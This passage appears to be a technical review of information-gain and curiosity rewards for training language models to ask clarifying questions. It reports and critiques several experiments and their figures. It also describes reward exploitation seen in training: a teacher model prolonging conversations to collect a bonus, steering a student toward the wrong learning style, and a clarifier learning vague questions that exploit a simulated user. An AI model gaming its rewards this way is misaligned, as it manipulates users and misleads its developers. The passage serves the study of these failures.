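Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, rewarded a model for learning about its user. In their main experiment, the model teaches a simulated student who has one of two hidden learning styles, such as a preference for stories or for hands-on activities. After each turn, a separate model, Gemma 7B, estimates the probability of each style from the conversation. The teacher earns an ordinary reward for good lessons, plus a bonus based on the probability estimated for the student's true style.

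The researchers compared several ways to calculate the bonus. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the resulting conversations against those of a teacher trained without any bonus:

| Bonus for each turn | Wins on adapting to the student | Wins on overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Rise in the log-probability | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| The probability itself, less 0.5 | 63.0% | 40.5% |

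The last bonus made conversations longer. Suppose the probability of the right style rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first turn and stays there through the fifth. A bonus for the rise adds 0.4 to the reward once, while a bonus for the level above 0.5 adds 0.4 every turn, or 2.0 in total, so the teacher gains by continuing to talk. In one conversation, the teacher trained this way opened with "Hey, so, so curious how you learn best?" The question expresses curiosity and is useful, but the bonus caused the long conversation that followed.

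Another bonus rewarded the teacher for reducing uncertainty about the student's style, regardless of which style the estimate favored. This led to what Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In their example, a student says they prefer stories, but the teacher insists on hands-on activities. If this makes Gemma's estimate more certain that the student likes hands-on work, the teacher gets the same bonus as it would for finding out the student's real preference. The teacher trained without a bonus behaved similarly, which the researchers attributed partly to the ordinary reward, because it ignored the student's style.

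Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus for the rise in some quantity makes the best overall behavior easier to learn without changing what that behavior is. For conversations that end, the usual proof requires the quantity's final level to be treated as zero, and this design doesn't meet that condition. The rises add up to the difference between the first and last estimates, so a teacher that finds out more earns more, whether or not the lesson improves. If the theorem did apply, the teacher would end up asking only what the lesson reward justified.

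The students in this experiment differed in only one way, and some stated their preference without being asked. In a harder task, an adviser recommended exercise to users with 20 attributes, 15 of them irrelevant. The target was the right type of exercise rather than the full list of attributes, which is sensible because a question about an irrelevant hobby then earns no reward.

### Belief in the user's goal

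Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied the reward to agents that use tools. Their tasks come from τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A small separate model, the clarifier, reads the record after each of the agent's tool calls and either asks the customer one question or stays silent.

The target is the customer's full goal. Another model first rewrites the goal as plain sentences and removes personality descriptions such as "shy". The reward is the basic formula divided by the number of tokens in the goal:

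reward = (1 / L) × [log p(goal | history, question, reply) − log p(goal | history)]

Without the division by L, long goals would produce larger rewards than short ones. Silence earns exactly zero.

In one case, a customer wants to exchange size 6 sneakers for a gray leather pair in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. A question that only confirmed the exchange lowered the goal's average log-probability per token from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. A question about the payment method raised it from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, making each token of the goal about 1.9 times as probable on average. Deng and colleagues attribute the gain to the gift card number. But the simulated customer also repeated the size, color and material of the old shoes, which the question hadn't asked about, so some of the gain may come from those details.

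The researchers' first attempt at training failed because the simulated customer was too helpful. When the clarifier asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the customer revealed the next part of its goal, so the clarifier learned to keep asking vague questions like this. The researchers then wrote a strict customer for training, which answered such questions with "No, that's all" and revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

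They trained the clarifier, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The training data came from the shop only. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Clarifier | Shop tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge model's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
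| Trained on the first term of the reward only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the full reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer states the full goal at once | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

The number of questions clearly fell, from 4.2 to 1.3, but success improved only slightly, by about two of the 115 shop tasks and one or two of the 50 airline tasks. There was little room for improvement, because this agent failed most tasks even with complete information. Deng and colleagues suggest that the trained clarifier beat full information on airline tasks because it delivered the details gradually, but the difference was less than one task, which is too small to support that explanation.

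The fourth row is puzzling because the two versions should train the same clarifier. DAPO scores each question against the average of a group sampled at the same point in the conversation, and the second term of the reward is the same for the whole group, so it should cancel out. Unless the two versions treated silence differently, the gap between 10.0% and 17.3%, which is fewer than four airline tasks, is probably due to chance.

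Deng and colleagues report that the trained clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 points. However, their averages for the shop (24.2%) and the airline (29.9%) give 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. This calculation weights the shop and the airline equally, though the shop has more than twice as many tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, the gain is about 2.6 points. The gain was positive for all five agents, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the overall result than for any single agent's gain.

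A good question can come too late. In one airline task, a customer asked for a better cabin for "up to $600" without making clear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier acts only after a tool call, so by the time it asked which the customer meant, the agent had already changed the booking.

A more basic problem with using silence as the zero point is that the reward gives a model no reason to stay silent, because the expected information gain of a question is never negative when the probabilities are accurate. The redundant question about the sneakers lost 0.05 only because the extra text made the small model's probabilities slightly less accurate. A better model might reduce this error, and a pointless question would then earn about zero, the same as silence.

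*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) extends the reward to looking things up. The method first determines whether the missing information should come from the user or from the agent's environment. It rewards questions to the user for information about the user's goal, and checks of the environment for information about the correct next action. An agent adding an export button could earn a reward for finding the date format in the files as well as for asking the user about cancelled orders.

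### Removing the reply and leaving the question

*CIGAsk*, the method that Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, introduced in September 2026, makes two changes to the formula. It calculates

gain = log p(answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(answer | same conversation without the reply)

where the target is the correct final answer. The question stays in both halves. In the version by Deng and colleagues, the second half leaves out the question as well, so a question that guesses the goal correctly could raise the goal's probability by its own wording. Here only the user's reply can earn a reward.

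The other change is that a frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities. If the model in training calculates them, its scores shift as it learns. In a test, a model trained that way asked questions on 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for one trained with the frozen copy. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Deng and colleagues got steadily rising rewards with a model that scored its own questions, so freezing may not always matter this much.

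Most of the experiments use PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts. In one question, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, got no new information, and gave the wrong answer, 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct answer, 73,260.

GPT-4o plays the user and has access to the intended meaning. To prevent leaks, the researchers instruct it not to mention amounts or percentages, to give only the one detail the question is about, to keep replies to 20 words or fewer, and to push back on vague questions. These instructions do more to prevent leaks than limiting the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats. The leaked "noon" earned 1.56 nats, which is within that limit.

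Training uses GRPO with three rewards. The first scores the final answer by its overlap with the correct one (F1). The second is the gain, multiplied by 0.3. The third depends on human labels of ambiguity. On an ambiguous request, the model receives 0.3 if it asks and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 if it asks and receives nothing if it doesn't. Failing to ask about an ambiguous request therefore lowers this reward by 0.6 relative to asking, twice the penalty for asking about a clear one.

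| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer score (F1) | Asks: ambiguous | Asks: clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained to imitate good conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity labels | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
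| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding the gain improved the answers with or without the labels, but the model learned when to ask mostly from the labels. This is probably because the training, as usual in GRPO, counts each gain only relative to the group's average. If three questions gain 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 nats, the first gets a positive score, the second gets zero, and the third gets a negative score even though it helped. Since the scores only compare questions with one another, they don't encourage the model in general to ask instead of answering.

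Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the full version would ask a question on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About 60% of the requests it asks about would therefore be clear, although Li and colleagues describe the result as strongly selective. The same training worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked a question on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. By the same calculation, more than 80% of the requests it asked about would be ambiguous.

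That Gemma version also scored higher than SGP, an earlier method applied to the same model (0.774 compared with 0.726), though the two tests differed in their details. On everyday trivia questions, which it hadn't trained on, the Qwen version asked a question of its own in fewer than 10% of cases and answered about as well as before.

The gain depends on how accurately the simulated user replies. When a 7B model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the answer score barely changed (0.783). With a 3B model, the score fell to 0.677, and the assistant asked questions on only 46% of ambiguous requests. In eight conversations that the researchers checked by hand, the 3B user's reply matched its intended meaning only once. For example, it said "research and development" when it was supposed to mean sales and administrative expenses. The reward would have penalized the good question that prompted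 this reply.

### When nobody knows the target

All of these methods need a training target, which comes from a dataset, a stronger model or the simulated user's instructions. Andukuri and colleagues showed that the stronger model isn't always necessary. When Llama 3 8B wrote its own ideal responses with access to the persona, the trained model won 65% of comparisons with the original, about the same as with GPT-4's ideal responses (66%). But someone still has to invent the persona. Records of real conversations rarely include what the user wanted, though a later correction such as "I meant the Maine office" could supply a target in some cases.

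*CLAIM* (2026) uses no target to measure how much information a clarifying question gains. Several models answer a request, a program groups answers with the same meaning, and the spread of answers across the groups gives an entropy. The models answer again after a simulated user has replied to a clarifying question. *CLAIM* calculates how far the entropy falls for each of several candidate questions and keeps the one with the largest fall as training data.

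A fall in entropy shows that the models have become more certain, but not that they are right. Suppose the answers are evenly split between Oregon and Maine, and a confusing question gets a reply that makes every model answer Oregon. The entropy falls by a full bit even if the office is in Maine, in which case a reward based on the target would be strongly negative. The same weakness let the teacher in the study by Wan and colleagues get a reward for making a student look like the wrong type. It probably does less harm in *CLAIM*, which uses entropy to select among finished questions, because the model has no direct way to learn to raise its score.

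### Gain without value

Even with a known target and no leaks, a question's gain can differ from its value. The gain depends on the *ratio* between two probabilities, but a user benefits from the *difference* between them. If the assistant's chance of answering correctly equals the probability it gives the target, a question with the usual penalty of 0.1 is worth the rise in probability minus 0.1:

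| Probability of the target | Gain | Rise in probability minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.39 nats | +0.50 |
| From 0.01 to 0.04 | 1.39 nats | −0.07 |
| From 0.5 to 1 | 0.69 nats | +0.40 |
| From 0.9 to 1 | 0.11 nats | 0 |

The second question gets the same reward as the first, although the assistant will almost certainly still be wrong. It gets twice the reward of the third, which removes all uncertainty. Wan and colleagues also tried using the rise in probability as the bonus, which avoids this problem and did slightly better than the logarithmic version at adapting to the student. The logarithm has an advantage when the target is long, because the probability of a whole paragraph is tiny both before and after a question, and only the ratio shows progress. A question that is one of several needed may also deserve credit for raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.04 if the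 next question can then raise it to 0.9.

What the target includes matters at least as much. A question about which floor the office is on earns nothing if the target is the time in Portland, but it earns a reward if the target is a full description of the user's situation that includes the floor. Deng and colleagues use full goals as the target, which could reward such questions. Such a target also gives extra weight to details that are hard to predict. A long gift card number can add more to the gain than the word "leather", even if getting the material wrong would be worse for the customer.

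The basic formula also ignores the user's effort. "Which year?" and "Could you go through last year's accounts and tell me which figure you mean?" earn the same reward if the replies are equally informative. Deng and colleagues leave it to the agent or an outside controller to weigh a question's benefit against the burden on the user. *CIGAsk* penalizes questions about clear requests, but for an ambiguous request it gives the same label reward for three questions as for one.

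A developer could subtract Sun and colleagues' effort penalties from the information reward. With *CIGAsk*'s weight of 0.3, a gain of 1.39 nats adds about 0.42, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for making the user think but less than the 0.5 penalty for sending them to the documentation. The developer would choose the weight by deciding how much of a user's time a nat is worth, and would have to check that choice with real users.

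### "Curiosity" about the model's own text

Several training methods with "curiosity" in their names or descriptions reward the model for writing something unusual for it, rather than for gaining information. The model usually earns this bonus while practicing on problems that already contain all the necessary information. The bonus is meant to stop the model from settling too early on one way of solving them.

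Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a response for being improbable according to the model that wrote it:

bonus = −(1 / T) × Σ log p(token | problem, earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. If every token in a solution had a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. The researchers cap the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward so that the model doesn't profit from writing strange but wrong solutions. Among correct solutions, the unfamiliar ones then earn more, and among wrong ones, the confident ones lose more. A second version uses several copies of the component that predicts how well a solution will turn out, and gives a bonus where their predictions disagree.

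The first bonus raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%, but only when the bonus faded or stopped during training. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout, the average stayed at 48.2%. The best version had no bonus during the last part of its training. The bonus therefore seems to work by temporarily pushing the model to try different solutions.

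i-MENTOR, which Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, now call IMAGINE, measures novelty with two small networks. One has random weights that never change and turns each response into a number. The other learns to predict that number. Its error is small for responses like those it has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as the bonus. Only wrong answers receive it, which encourages the model to fail in new ways until it finds something that works. With GRPO, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 67.1% to 71.3% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a total. Responses also became longer.

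*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes CD-RLHF, a method that adds a bonus to ordinary preference tuning. When the model picks an improbable token, a module estimates how unfamiliar the text so far is, and the bonus increases with unfamiliarity. The bonus is meant to make the model's replies to the same prompt more varied while keeping them good.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that novelty scores that take little compute can reward surprising wording as if it were meaningful exploration, and that a model can raise them by writing incoherent text. Even meaningful exploration takes place in training, where the developer's algorithm tries unusual solutions, checks which are correct and adjusts the model. The finished model doesn't ask questions or look anything up when it solves a mathematics problem, so a higher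 mathematics score can't show that it seeks information it lacks.

Greater variety doesn't show this either. Given the Portland request, a more varied model might write "9:00", "nine in the morning" and "tell them to have coffee ready for nine", and assume Oregon every time. It might also ask clarifying questions more often simply because they are among the less common replies, but then it should ask them on clear requests too. An evaluator can check by training two copies of a model, one with the novelty bonus and one without, and comparing how often each asks on matched ambiguous and clear requests. The published gains in mathematics, puzzles and variety are compatible with any result of this comparison.
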